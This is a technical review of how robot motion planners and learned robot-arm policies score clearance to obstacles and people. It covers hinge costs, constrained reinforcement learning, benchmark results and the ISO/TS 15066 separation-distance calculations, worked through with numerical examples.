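The hinge gives path A a cost of 0.11, for one step 0.11 m short of the margin, and path B a cost of 0.25, for five steps that are each 0.05 m short. The cost rises at the same rate on both sides of the object's surface, so the centimetre that takes the arm into the object adds 0.01, the same as the first centimetre inside the margin. Because the total adds the cost from every time step, a long stay at a harmless distance can outweigh a collision. Path B's total is 0.10 after two steps and passes path A's on the third. In constrained reinforcement learning, a budget of 0.20 on this cost would allow path A's collision but not path B's near pass.

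The CHOMP cost is lower for shallow intrusions, so path B needs five steps before its total exceeds path A's. The totals are close enough that the order depends on how the costs are summed. For a path made of separate positions, Ratliff and colleagues average the cost at the two ends of each move and multiply by the length of the move. Five positions make four moves. If each move has length L, path A costs 0.060 L and path B costs 0.050 L, so path B now has the lower cost. One more move at 5 cm raises path B to 0.0625 L, which is again higher than path A.

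### Making a collision count for more

As one remedy, *Bayes Net based highbrid Monte Carlo Optimization for Redundant Manipulator* (2023) keeps CHOMP's quadratic inside the margin but sets the cost to infinity once the signed distance is negative. Path A can then never score as safer than path B. However, every colliding path gets the same infinite score, so an optimizer that starts from one cannot use the cost to find changes that bring the path closer to free space.

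A finite penalty for contact keeps the slope, but its size must depend on episode length. In the example, any penalty above 0.14 makes path B preferable under the summed hinge cost. If path B lasted 50 steps, its cost would be 2.5 and the penalty would have to exceed 2.39. A penalty equal to the margin times the maximum number of steps is always enough, because a path without contact cannot cost more than that.

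A safety cost that ranks motions correctly still does not prevent collisions if the optimizer can trade it off against another cost. *FOCI* (2026) describes a planner for scenes reconstructed from images as clouds of soft blobs. The planner adds the obstacle cost to a cost on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and sometimes produces a motion that collides because it is smoother. *Using CHOMP Planner*, from the MoveIt motion-planning toolkit's documentation, describes an obstacle weight of 1.0 as a hard constraint. But in the objective that Ratliff and colleagues published, a finite weight only increases the penalty for contact.

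Constraints on each step avoid this trade. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out that such constraints do not let a low cost at one step offset an excess at another, as a limit on the total does. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) builds a training method on the related observation that limiting the largest violation in an episode is equivalent to enforcing safety in every state. For a distance rule, the largest violation occurs at the minimum clearance. Requiring a minimum clearance of at least zero rejects path A and accepts path B, however long path B lasts.

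The worst clearance is the same whether the arm spends a moment or a minute 5 cm from an obstacle. Like any minimum, it also has kinks. To avoid them, *CollisionIK* (2021) sums a smooth cost over the nearby obstacles.

Some planners use a cost to guide the search and a separate rule to decide whether the result is acceptable. *Close&Safe* (Singh, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) plans detours for arms that wipe or inspect a surface. Its search cost adds a weighted hinge on clearance to the length of the detour and its deviation from the intended path. After the search, the planner moves any configuration that is too close until it has the full margin, then checks the motion between configurations. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam and colleagues) formulates scene collision as a hard constraint at every time step, but its optimizer still follows the gradient of a collision cost, so the shape of that cost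 affects the search.

### How wide should the margin be?

A wider margin gives an earlier warning. Suppose a gripper moves at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 5 cm to stop. If it starts braking only when the cost becomes positive, a 10 cm margin leaves 5 cm to spare, which covers a delay of 0.1 s in sensing and computing. With a 3 cm margin, the gripper would hit the obstacle even without a delay. At 1 m/s it needs 20 cm to stop, so the 10 cm margin is also too narrow.

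A wide margin also penalizes more of the workspace. A gripper 10 cm wide needs a gap of at least 30 cm to pass between a hand and a laptop without penalty if the margin is 10 cm, or 16 cm if the margin is 3 cm. If the cup stands 6 cm from the laptop, the gripper has to enter a 10 cm margin to grasp it. A strict limit makes the task impossible, while with a cost the outcome depends on how much value is assigned to the task. When the task is to wipe a table, even the table repels the tool unless the designer exempts it. Singh and colleagues note this difficulty for methods based on repulsion.

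Hao's experiment shows both effects. When the pillars grew from the 3 cm radius used in training to 5.5 cm, policies trained with the hinge still reached the goal without a collision in 89.4% of episodes, compared with 9.5% for those trained without it. However, their paths were about 19% longer, and even with the original pillars, 5.7% of episodes ended short of the goal without a collision. The missed goals lay mostly at the far edge of the goal region, and Hao did not establish why. When the hinge's weight was doubled, 3 of 10 training runs never learned to reach the goal. The gripper also settled about 3 cm inside the margin, so the margin did not act as a minimum distance. A wider detour would have increased the path-length cost by more than it reduced the hinge cost.

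A margin that suits one scene may fail in another. *Unsupervised Path Regression Networks* (2020) compares two settings of CHOMP's collision cost on 150 planning problems. The success rate was 40.66% with the default weight and margin, and 79.33% after both were calibrated on a simple problem with one sphere. The paper's own cost, which needs no calibration, solved all 150.

### Weighting different hazards

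With several hazards, the total cost is usually a weighted sum, Σ wₖ cₖ, where cₖ is the cost for hazard k and wₖ is its weight. If the hand has weight 10 and the laptop weight 1, going 1 cm into the hand's margin adds as much to the total as going 10 cm into the laptop's. The weights therefore determine how injury is traded off against damage, and a large enough reduction in the laptop's cost can offset an intrusion into the hand's margin. Giving each hazard its own cost budget prevents this trade-off.

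A heavier weight pushes the arm away more strongly once the arm is inside the margin, but only a wider margin makes the arm respond sooner. A hand usually needs both a heavier weight and a wider margin.

Some objects need little protection. *IMPACT* (2025) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to estimate which objects can tolerate contact. For example, brushing against a soft pillow does less harm than toppling a glass vase. The resulting cost map also depends on the direction of the push, which a single distance cannot represent.

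### ForesightSafety-VLA

Benchmarks need cost functions too, because a policy can finish its task after a collision or a long series of near misses. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *ForesightSafety-VLA*, a simulated benchmark that records both. They composed its 66 scenarios by hand from objects and tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, using five robot types. They added hazards such as hot cookware, tightened limits on force and clearance, and required some actions to happen in order, such as opening a container before putting something in.

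Five channels monitor each episode. Each computes a signed margin qₖ, which is positive when there is room to spare and negative after a violation.

| Channel | Signed margin | Is it a distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal/Energy | Distance to a heated region, minus the minimum safe radius | Yes |
| Spatial Boundary | Clearance, minus the minimum gap | Yes |
| Collaborative | Separation between two robot arms, minus the minimum spacing | Yes |
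| Force/Torque | Allowed contact force, minus measured force | No |
| Temporal Sequence | A number derived from whether the required earlier steps have happened | No |

The thermal channel measures how close the arm or an object is to something hot, not temperature. The "collaborative" channel concerns cooperation between two arms, so it does not measure the distance to a person. The force margin, like any contact cost, gives no warning of an approaching collision.

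Each channel has a hard threshold at zero and a soft threshold εₖ above it. Between the two is a warning region, where cost accumulates although no violation has occurred:

cₖ = gₖ( max(0, εₖ − qₖ) )

CC = Σₜ Σₖ wₖ cₖ

The function gₖ never decreases, so a deeper intrusion never has a lower cost than a shallower one. For a distance channel, the cost is a hinge whose margin equals the minimum gap plus εₖ. Other channels cover side effects such as spills and displaced objects. CC is the cumulative safety cost, and risk exposure time (RET) is the number of steps on which at least one channel is below its soft threshold.

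For the two paths above, with a minimum gap of zero, a soft threshold of 0.10 m, a weight of 1 and no reshaping by gₖ, CC is 0.11 for path A and 0.25 for path B. RET is 1 step for path A and 5 for path B. Path A therefore scores better on both measures, even though it collides. The benchmark still identifies the collision because it records hard violations separately and classifies every episode as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. It also reports a safety-adjusted success rate, which gives each safe success a credit of exp(−CC/T), where T is the number of steps, and gives all other episodes no credit. Path A would earn 0, and path B would earn 0.95 if it completed the task.

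Lyu and colleagues give full results for four policies. OpenVLA-oft is a VLA policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, RDT and DP generate motions by diffusion, and ACT imitates demonstrations directly. Each result is an average over 50 episodes for one policy, task and setting, and CC here is also normalized.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | CC | Adjusted success |
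|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 | 0.12 |

Even the best of the four policies violated a hard threshold in 21% of episodes, and ACT did so in 49%. Among the episodes that ordinary scoring would count as successes, 12.5% of OpenVLA-oft's and 37.5% of ACT's were unsafe. More than half of ACT's failures also involved a violation, so the weaker policies did not fail because they were cautious. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on perception and control rather than on safety filters alone. The results fit the first part, but the experiments included no filter, so they cannot show how much one would have helped.

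The results by category cover the strongest and weakest of the four policies:

| Category | OpenVLA-oft, safe success | OpenVLA-oft, CC | ACT, safe success | ACT, CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal/Energy | 35% | 0.26 | 12% | 0.54 |
| Spatial Boundary | 39% | 0.22 | 16% | 0.47 |
| Force/Torque | 46% | 0.17 | 22% | 0.40 |
| Collaborative | 44% | 0.16 | 23% | 0.34 |
| Temporal Sequence | 47% | 0.14 | 27% | 0.29 |

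Lyu and colleagues attribute the poor results in the first two categories to the fine spatial reasoning that nearby hazards require. That explanation doesn't easily fit the Collaborative category, which also depends on a distance but has the second-lowest cost for both policies. The categories also use different scenarios, and some may be harder than others. The paper doesn't give numerical values for the thresholds and weights, or formulas for the functions gₖ, so readers can't convert a CC of 0.26 into centimetres or tell how much of the gap between categories comes from those choices.

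Another test varied the conditions in 10 of the scenarios for five policies, including the newer VLA policies Pi0 and Pi0.5, which did best. Tighter layouts and added hazards reduced safety most. Rewording instructions had little effect, but ambiguous, unsafe or manipulated instructions caused a sharp drop. As camera images got worse, CC rose before the success rate fell sharply, so a policy could still complete tasks while passing closer to hazards.

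In one episode, a robot successfully lifted a pot but spent about 62% of the time in at least one warning or violation region. The Spatial Boundary channel was below its soft threshold for about 60% of the episode and briefly crossed the hard one. The Thermal/Energy channel was below its soft threshold for about 40% and never crossed the hard one, so a count of violations would have missed the heat exposure. The two warnings must have overlapped for at least 38% of the episode. CC adds the costs of both channels during that overlap, while RET counts each step once.

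## Do policies trained on distance constraints learn to keep clear?

Training can make a robot policy collide far less often, but the policies in the studies below still hit things. Most were trained with a cost based on contact rather than distance. The usual method limits the policy's total cost. Another method lets the policy choose only motions that respect the constraint, which protects the robot even while the policy is learning. A policy can also learn by imitating collision-free demonstrations.

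### A price that follows the budget

Lagrangian training keeps the expected cost within its budget, here called b, by putting a price on cost. The price is a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA policy this way by alternating two updates:

1. Change the policy to favour actions with a high value of (Aᵣ − λ A꜀) / (1 + λ). Aᵣ is the extra reward that an action brings compared with the policy's average behaviour in the same situation, and A꜀ is the extra cost.
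2. Change the multiplier to λ + α (J − b), but never below zero. J is the policy's average cost per episode, and α sets the size of the step.

Zhang and colleagues started λ at 0.001 and set α to 0.035. They set the cost limit b to a fifth of the cost of FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same starting policy for task success alone. On a task of finding an object in a house, FLaRe's cost settled at 11.6, so b was 2.32. For a policy with a cost of 11.6, the formula raises λ by 0.32 per update, so after three updates the cost counts about as much as the reward. Once the average cost drops to 1.85, λ falls by 0.016 per update and the reward slowly starts to count for more again. The cost usually fell below the limit within about the first 1 million of 15 million training steps. Adjusting λ during training also gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

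The multiplier λ responds only to the average, so it stops rising even if a few episodes are very bad, as long as the rest are clean. The average covers only the scenes used in training. After training, λ is no longer used, and the robot runs the network without any check on its commands. *VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA for not enforcing a boundary while the robot is moving.

### What SafeVLA's costs measure

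SafeVLA's robot is a simulated mobile base with an arm. It moves through computer-generated houses and has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Five types of event each add 1 to the cost:

| Cost type | What triggers it | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a place where little of the surrounding floor is reachable | Contact |
| Blind spot | The robot collides with an object that it saw earlier but no longer sees | Contact |
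| Fragile collection | The robot touches an object in a dense group, and the object's state changes | Contact and object change |
| Critical point | An object that a slight push would dislodge, such as a knife on a table edge, changes state | Object change |
| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches a listed hazard, such as a gas canister, and its state changes | Contact and object change |

None of these costs is a distance. The corner cost uses a radius, but only to decide whether a place counts as a corner. Near misses add no cost, so SafeVLA can show whether training reduces contact but not whether the robot learns to keep a margin.

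It reduced contact a great deal. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe in houses that neither had seen in training.

| Task | FLaRe, success | FLaRe, cost | SafeVLA, success | SafeVLA, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.36 | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.08 | 92.8% | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 43.36 | 63.7% | 8.08 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and success rose slightly on each. A version of FLaRe that subtracted the costs from the reward had higher costs and lower success than SafeVLA in every task. SafeVLA still averaged between eight and nine violations per episode on the combined task (the paper gives 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another). A budget set at a fifth of the cost of a policy that ignores safety still allows many collisions.

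Zhang and colleagues also report that SafeVLA eliminated episodes with a cost above 10 and cut the worst cost to 1/35 of FLaRe's. A maximum of 10 or less is hard to reconcile with an average of 8 or 9 on the combined task, so these results probably come from an easier task.

Corner violations fell from 7.79 per episode under FLaRe to 0.54, and blind-spot violations from 3.73 to 1.09, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five cost types, which is true compared with the policy they started from but not compared with FLaRe. Contact with dangerous equipment was rare, so the rise may be chance. But the training procedure does allow trade-offs between hazards, because it adds the five costs together and applies one budget and one multiplier to the sum. It also counts all violations equally, which Zhang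 and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

Later work tries to provide a training signal before a violation occurs. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA policy on future safety costs that a video model predicts from the robot's actions. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns to recognise states from which a violation is likely, and reports a 57% lower average cost than SafeVLA.

### An arm trained on a distance

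In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) included a distance among their training costs. They used a six-joint arm made by their company, Neuromeka, and a depth camera beside the table. They trained the policy in simulation with four costs, each either 0 or 1. One applies when the arm's body collides, another when the gripper moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and a third when a joint exceeds 80% of its speed limit. The fourth applies when any corner of a box around the tool comes within 2.5 cm of an obstacle.

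The box changes size from episode to episode, so the policy learns to handle tools of different shapes. An operator can choose between "Protective" mode, which applies the 2.5 cm rule, and "Engage" mode, which allows contact so that the margin does not block a grasp.

The distance cost checks only a box's eight corners, so a thin rod could enter through one of the faces without triggering it. The largest box in the real-robot tests measured 15 × 15 × 35 cm, and the center of its long face is 19 cm from the nearest corner.

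Lee and colleagues trained with P3O, a method that adds a penalty when the expected cost exceeds its limit instead of adjusting a multiplier. They also trained a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation from the current state. With c for the cost at the current step, its value V satisfies:

V(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E( V(s′) )

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later events less weight. If γ is 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen 22 steps ahead gives a value of 0.80. Lee and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8, and their system runs at 50 steps per second, so with this γ the value would reach the threshold 0.44 s before the collision. Below the threshold, a conventional controller refines the policy's output to reach the target accurately, and above it, the policy's commands go straight to the arm.

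In simulation, the policy usually kept the tool 2.5 cm clear, as measured by the corner test, but often failed to complete the motion. Over 20,000 ten-second episodes, it broke the tool's distance rule in 1.31% of episodes in Protective mode. The arm's body collided in 0.42%, and the policy succeeded in 67.3%.

In another simulated test, an obstacle moved towards the gripper while the gripper crossed the workspace at 0.25 m/s. Lee and colleagues compared the policy with Khatib's potential fields and with MPPI, a controller that repeatedly samples thousands of possible motions and combines the better ones. They ran 50 trials for each condition.

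| Obstacle information | Controller | Success, still obstacle | Collisions at 0.2 m/s | Collisions at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position and shape | Potential fields | 100% | 2% | 18% |
| Exact position and shape | MPPI | 100% | 6% | 56% |
| Convex hull around camera points | Potential fields | 54% | 78% | 82% |
| Convex hull around camera points | MPPI | 72% | 50% | 72% |
| Learned distance field | Potential fields | 96% | 8% | 38% |
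| Learned distance field | MPPI | 100% | 16% | 65% |
| Learned occupancy grid | Trained policy | 100% | 6% | 36% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that their system outperforms both rivals. However, at the higher speed it collided in 36% of trials, compared with 38% for potential fields with a learned distance field, a difference of one trial in 50. Given exact information, potential fields collided half as often as the trained policy. Better perception made a much larger difference, with the potential-field controller's collision rate falling from 82% to 38% when a learned distance field replaced the convex hull. The hull was too small because it covered only the part of the obstacle that the camera could see.

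The comparison leaves out the policy's speed advantage, because the simulation paused while each controller computed. On a desktop computer, the full system took about 6 ms per action. The planner cuRobo, an earlier version of cuRoboV2, took 468 ms on average to plan a motion.

### Restricting the actions

A budget allows the policy to try unsafe motions and then charges for them. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", removes those motions from the choices available. Suppose the arm must keep its clearance d above a margin m. The method works as follows:

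1. Separate the joint angles q, which the robot controls, from everything it does not control, such as the position of a person's hand.
2. Turn the inequality d ≥ m into an equation by adding a slack variable μ, which represents the unused clearance. A simple version is d(q) − m − ½μ² = 0.
3. Treat all the pairs (q, μ) that satisfy the equation as a surface, called the constraint manifold. Every point on it is a configuration with enough clearance.
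4. Find the directions that stay on the surface. With q̇ for the joint velocities and μ̇ for the rate of change of the slack, they satisfy ∇d · q̇ = μ μ̇. Together they form the tangent space.
5. Let the policy choose a combination of those directions, and convert it into joint velocities.

An arm with n joints still has n independent directions, however many constraints apply, so the policy outputs as many numbers as before. The constraints instead change the motion that each number produces. For example, the elbow of the earlier two-joint arm starts 15.1 cm from the zone, with a margin of 10 cm, and the policy keeps issuing the same command, of size 1, towards the zone. This command first turns the shoulder at 0.54 radians per second. The shoulder slows to 0.28 radians per second when the clearance has shrunk to 11 cm, and stops at 10 cm. The elbow joint remains free throughout, because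 bending it does not change the clearance here.

In a real controller, small errors push the arm off the surface, and a moving hand shifts the surface itself. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) writes the full command as:

a = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s) a_policy

The matrix B holds the tangent directions. The drift term compensates for changes the robot does not control, and the error term brings the arm back to the surface.

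*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extended this method to mobile robots and to work near people. It defined the constraint with learned distance fields, the same kind of model as ReDSDF, so the protected region could follow the shape of a body rather than being approximated by a few spheres. It also changed the original formulation to make the calculation more stable. The study covered human-robot interaction in simulation and on a real robot, but it predates VLA policies in their current form.

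Its claim was limited to local safety, meaning that each step respects the constraint, which does not guarantee safety over a longer period. Suppose a hand approaches at 1 m/s and the gripper can retreat at only 0.5 m/s. While the hand is far away, the method can let the gripper move into a corner without violating the constraint. Once the hand is close, there may be no joint motion fast enough to keep the required distance. To avoid this, the constraint would have to account for speed and the room left for retreat, as well as the current distance.

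*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) added theory and a test on a real robot playing air hockey. It proves that an arm starting close enough to the surface converges to it, and that disturbances cause only bounded violations. A designer can widen the margin to cover these violations, but has to know how large the disturbances can be.

The 2025 version works as a layer on top of a VLA policy. Spheres cover the critical parts of the arm, and each sphere gives a distance constraint. The layer has to run faster than the policy because the arm moves between policy outputs. The VLA policy itself has not learned to keep clear. The layer changes the policy's commands, and the protection disappears without it.

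### Imitating a planner

Most VLA policies learn from demonstrations, so another approach is to train them only on safe ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, produced 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for 40 simulated tasks. A person specified only a few key poses for each task, such as where to grasp and where to release. The planner cuRobo computed full motions around the obstacles in many layouts, and people screened the results. This took 1.8 minutes of human work per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot by hand.

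The planner had to keep the arm and the held object from overlapping any obstacle, but it did not have to leave a margin. The benchmark's scoring does not require one either. An obstacle violation ends the episode as a failure, but it occurs only when the physics engine registers contact, so a successful episode can include a very near miss.

In one group of tasks, the arm has to work around a simulated human hand that holds an object in the air. The benchmark has 462 of these hand-object pairs. The hand stays still at level L0 and moves at L1. At L2, the hand's pose and the object it holds do not appear in the training demonstrations. The table gives the success rates of eight policies trained on these demonstrations.

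| Policy | L0, still hand | L1, moving hand | L2, new hand and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 50.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 44.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| UniVLA | 18.0% | 30.0% | 19.3% |
| Pi0 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| OpenVLA | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% |

Seven of the eight policies did better with a moving hand than with a still one. This suggests that the levels are a poor scale of difficulty, but it does not show that moving hands are easier to avoid, because each level uses different tasks. Most of the stronger policies did slightly worse at L2 than at L0, and only OpenVLA-oft did much worse.

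Most failures had causes other than collisions. Pi0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of its L2 episodes and collided in 10.0%, so nearly 39% failed in other ways. Cui and colleagues describe policies that stopped too cautiously, swung back and forth until time ran out, or grasped the wrong object without hitting anything. cuRobo, which planned the paths the policies learned from, succeeded in 87.0% of episodes and never collided, but it had full knowledge of the scene and a collision check that the policies did not acquire.

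More demonstrations helped only a little. With 50 per task instead of 500, Pi0.5 collided in 12.7% of episodes. If each figure comes from 150 episodes, as the test procedure implies, the extra data prevented four collisions, which could easily be chance. The demonstrations contain only safe motions, so if a small error takes the arm off the demonstrated path and towards the hand, the policy has no example of what to avoid. Cui and colleagues list the lack of unsafe examples as a limitation, and for their tests on a real robot they added a filter based on a control barrier function.

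### New rooms, new objects, new positions

Learned avoidance seems to hold up better when a scene's appearance changes than when its layout does, though the evidence is uneven. Cui and colleagues tested Pi0.5 on a table with stationary obstacles, changing one condition at a time. Its collision rate was 2.7% in the original scenes, 3.3% with objects it had not seen in training, and 6.3% with objects in new positions. Its success rate hardly changed (58.0%, 56.7% and 56.3%, respectively), so measuring success alone would not have revealed most of the added risk.

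When Cui and colleagues removed all the obstacles, Pi0.5 took a direct path to the target instead of replaying the detours from its demonstrations. This shows that the policy responds to the presence of obstacles, but not that it can judge how far away they are.

SafeVLA was more sensitive to appearance than Pi0.5. On the task of finding an object, new colours on the walls and floors raised its cost from 1.85 to 3.10, new lighting raised it to 2.49, and new materials on the objects raised it to 2.98. All three exceed the training budget of 2.32, so changing the scene's appearance was enough to break the constraint that the multiplier had enforced. On the combined task, new colours raised the cost to 15.3. These costs are still well below FLaRe's in ordinary scenes. Cui and colleagues varied textures and lighting throughout their demonstrations, which may explain why Pi0.5 was less affected,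 but the two studies use different robots and measures.

SafeVLA also did well in unfamiliar types of buildings, such as shops and hospitals, where its average cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe. In scenes where the task was practically impossible, SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations, while FLaRe kept colliding and averaged 71.7. Much of SafeVLA's advantage seems to come from the variety of its training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the cost on the object-finding task was 5.01, slightly worse than the 4.76 for the version of FLaRe that subtracted costs from its reward.

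SafeVLA was also tested on five kinds of violation that GPT-4 had identified from recordings and that were not among the training costs, such as hitting a wall or getting stuck in a doorway. These violations totalled 0.53 per episode, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original costs already covered at least 95% of the events in each new category, so this is weak evidence that the policy can follow a new safety rule.

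ATACOM depends much less on what the policy was trained on. Its constraint uses the distance measured at run time, so a new obstacle affects the constraint as soon as it appears in the distance field. An obstacle that the cameras miss has no effect, even if it appeared often in training.

The two approaches also differ in how the margin can be widened. With ATACOM, an engineer can change the value of m, although the policy may then need retraining to complete its task. SafeVLA and the policies trained on LIBERO-Safety have no such setting. Lee and colleagues' policy has a partial one, because the operator specifies the size of the box around the tool. In their tests, a larger box made the arm stay farther from the table and the obstacle. Adding 10 cm to each side would therefore add a margin around the tool, but not the elbow, as long as the box stayed within the range of sizes used in training.

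## How far should an arm stay from a moving person?

A moving hand can need a much wider margin than a laptop, because the hand can keep approaching while the arm stops. The gripper in the earlier margin example, moving at 0.5 m/s with a delay of 0.1 s, needs 10 cm and 0.3 s to stop, including the delay. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 48 cm, so the gripper has to start reacting when the person is at least 58 cm away. At 1 m/s, the gripper needs 30 cm and 0.5 s to stop, the person covers 80 cm, and the required distance rises to 1.10 m.

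A fixed margin of 1.10 m would cover both cases, but it would also stop an arm that was moving at only 5 cm/s or moving away from the person, so an arm in a shared workspace would hardly ever move. Factories instead use speed and separation monitoring, under which a robot must slow or stop so that a person cannot reach it while it is moving. The required distance then depends on how fast the person and the robot are moving.

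### Adding up the distance

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 defines this distance, the protective separation distance, as a sum of six terms. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, write it as:

Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

The first three terms depend on the person's speed towards the robot (vₕ), the robot's speed towards the person (vᵣ), the robot's reaction time (Tᵣ) and its braking time (Tₛ). In the following example, the person walks at 1.6 m/s, and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes uniformly in 0.3 s.

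| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | The person's travel until the robot has stopped | vₕ (Tᵣ + Tₛ) | 0.64 m |
| Sᵣ | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | vᵣ Tᵣ | 0.10 m |
| Sₛ | The robot's travel while braking | ½ vᵣ Tₛ | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can get past the sensor's boundary before detection | Depends on the sensor | 0.20 m for C, Z_d and Zᵣ together |
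| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor | Included above |
| Zᵣ | Error in the robot's position | Depends on the robot | Included above |
| Sₚ | Total | | 1.09 m |

The person's travel makes up more than half of the total distance. It depends on how long the robot takes to stop, so slowing the robot shortens both the robot's travel and the person's. At 0.5 m/s, with the same deceleration, the robot brakes in 0.15 s. Its travel falls from 0.25 to 0.09 m and the person's from 0.64 to 0.40 m, which brings the total distance down to 0.69 m.

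The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, a standard for placing light curtains and similar sensors. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) also gives the standard's value for a reaching hand or arm, 2.0 m/s, which would raise the distance in the example from 1.09 to 1.25 m. For a light curtain, the intrusion term in millimetres is 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects down to 30 mm therefore adds 12.8 cm.

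The calculation assumes that the robot holds its speed during the reaction time, but a learned policy may be speeding up then. If the arm in the example accelerates at 3.33 m/s² for the 0.1 s before it reacts, it reaches 1.33 m/s and then takes 0.4 s to brake. The required separation rises from 1.09 m to 1.38 m.

Optimistic inputs can shrink the calculated separation distance several-fold. Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, calculate 0.236 m for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, before allowing for intrusion and errors in the person's position. They use a stopping time of 100 ms and a braking distance of 50 mm, but an arm that brakes uniformly from 5 m/s in 100 ms travels 250 mm, which raises the total to 0.436 m. They also use a reaction time of 4 ms, which is only two cycles of the arm's control loop. If detecting the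 person and triggering the brakes takes 100 ms instead, the total rises to 1.07 m, more than four times the original figure.

### The 2025 standard

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the integrators who build robots into workplaces. The 2011 edition did not address collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, so a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, covered them in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that ISO 10218-2:2025, the part for integrators, incorporates part of the specification's content.

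Part 1 of the new edition excludes household consumer products and service robots that interact with the public. It would therefore not cover a kitchen robot that carries a cup past someone's hand, although the robot's stopping distance is calculated the same way.

### From a measured distance to a speed limit

A controller usually needs the calculation in reverse, because it measures the distance and has to choose a speed. If the arm always brakes at a constant deceleration a, stopping from speed v takes v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, use a single allowance C and solve for the highest permitted speed towards the person at a measured distance S:

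v_max = √( vₕ² + (a Tᵣ)² + 2a (S − C) ) − a Tᵣ − vₕ

In the example, a is 3.33 m/s² and C is 0.20 m. With the person 0.80 m away, the speed limit is 0.65 m/s. The limit falls to zero at a separation of 0.36 m, which is the distance the person covers during the reaction time plus the allowance C.

Many factory cells use a simpler method. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a wider warning field around it. The robot stops when somebody enters the protective field and runs at full speed when the warning field is clear. Between the two boundaries, its speed rises linearly with distance. Safety assessors can easily understand this ramp, which helps during acceptance tests.

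The table below shows the results of the full formula and two ramps for the example robot, whose normal speed is 1.0 m/s. The first ramp starts at the distance where the formula gives a speed of zero and ends where it gives 1.0 m/s. The second has a protective field sized for a robot at full speed and a warning field that ends at 2.00 m.

| Distance to person | Full formula | Ramp from 0.36 to 1.09 m | Ramp from 1.09 to 2.00 m |
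|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s | 0.19 m/s | 0 |
| 0.80 m | 0.65 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0 |
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0 |
| 1.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 2.00 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |

The formula's curve flattens as the distance grows, so a straight line between two points on it lies below it. The first ramp is therefore safe, and it is at most about 0.05 m/s slower than the formula allows. The second is safe too, but it stops the arm at distances where the formula would allow 0.65 m/s or more. A ramp with badly chosen ends can be unsafe. One from 0.20 to 0.80 m, for example, would allow 0.67 m/s at 0.60 m, where the formula permits only 0.38 m/s.

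### Direction and human speed

The limit applies only to motion towards the person. Pupa and colleagues use each link's Jacobian to calculate how fast that link is approaching the person. At every control step, their program finds the largest factor between 0 and 1 by which it can scale the arm's speed without any link exceeding its limit. The arm stays on its planned path, since swerving could cause another collision. If the factor drops too low, a planner searches for a new path.

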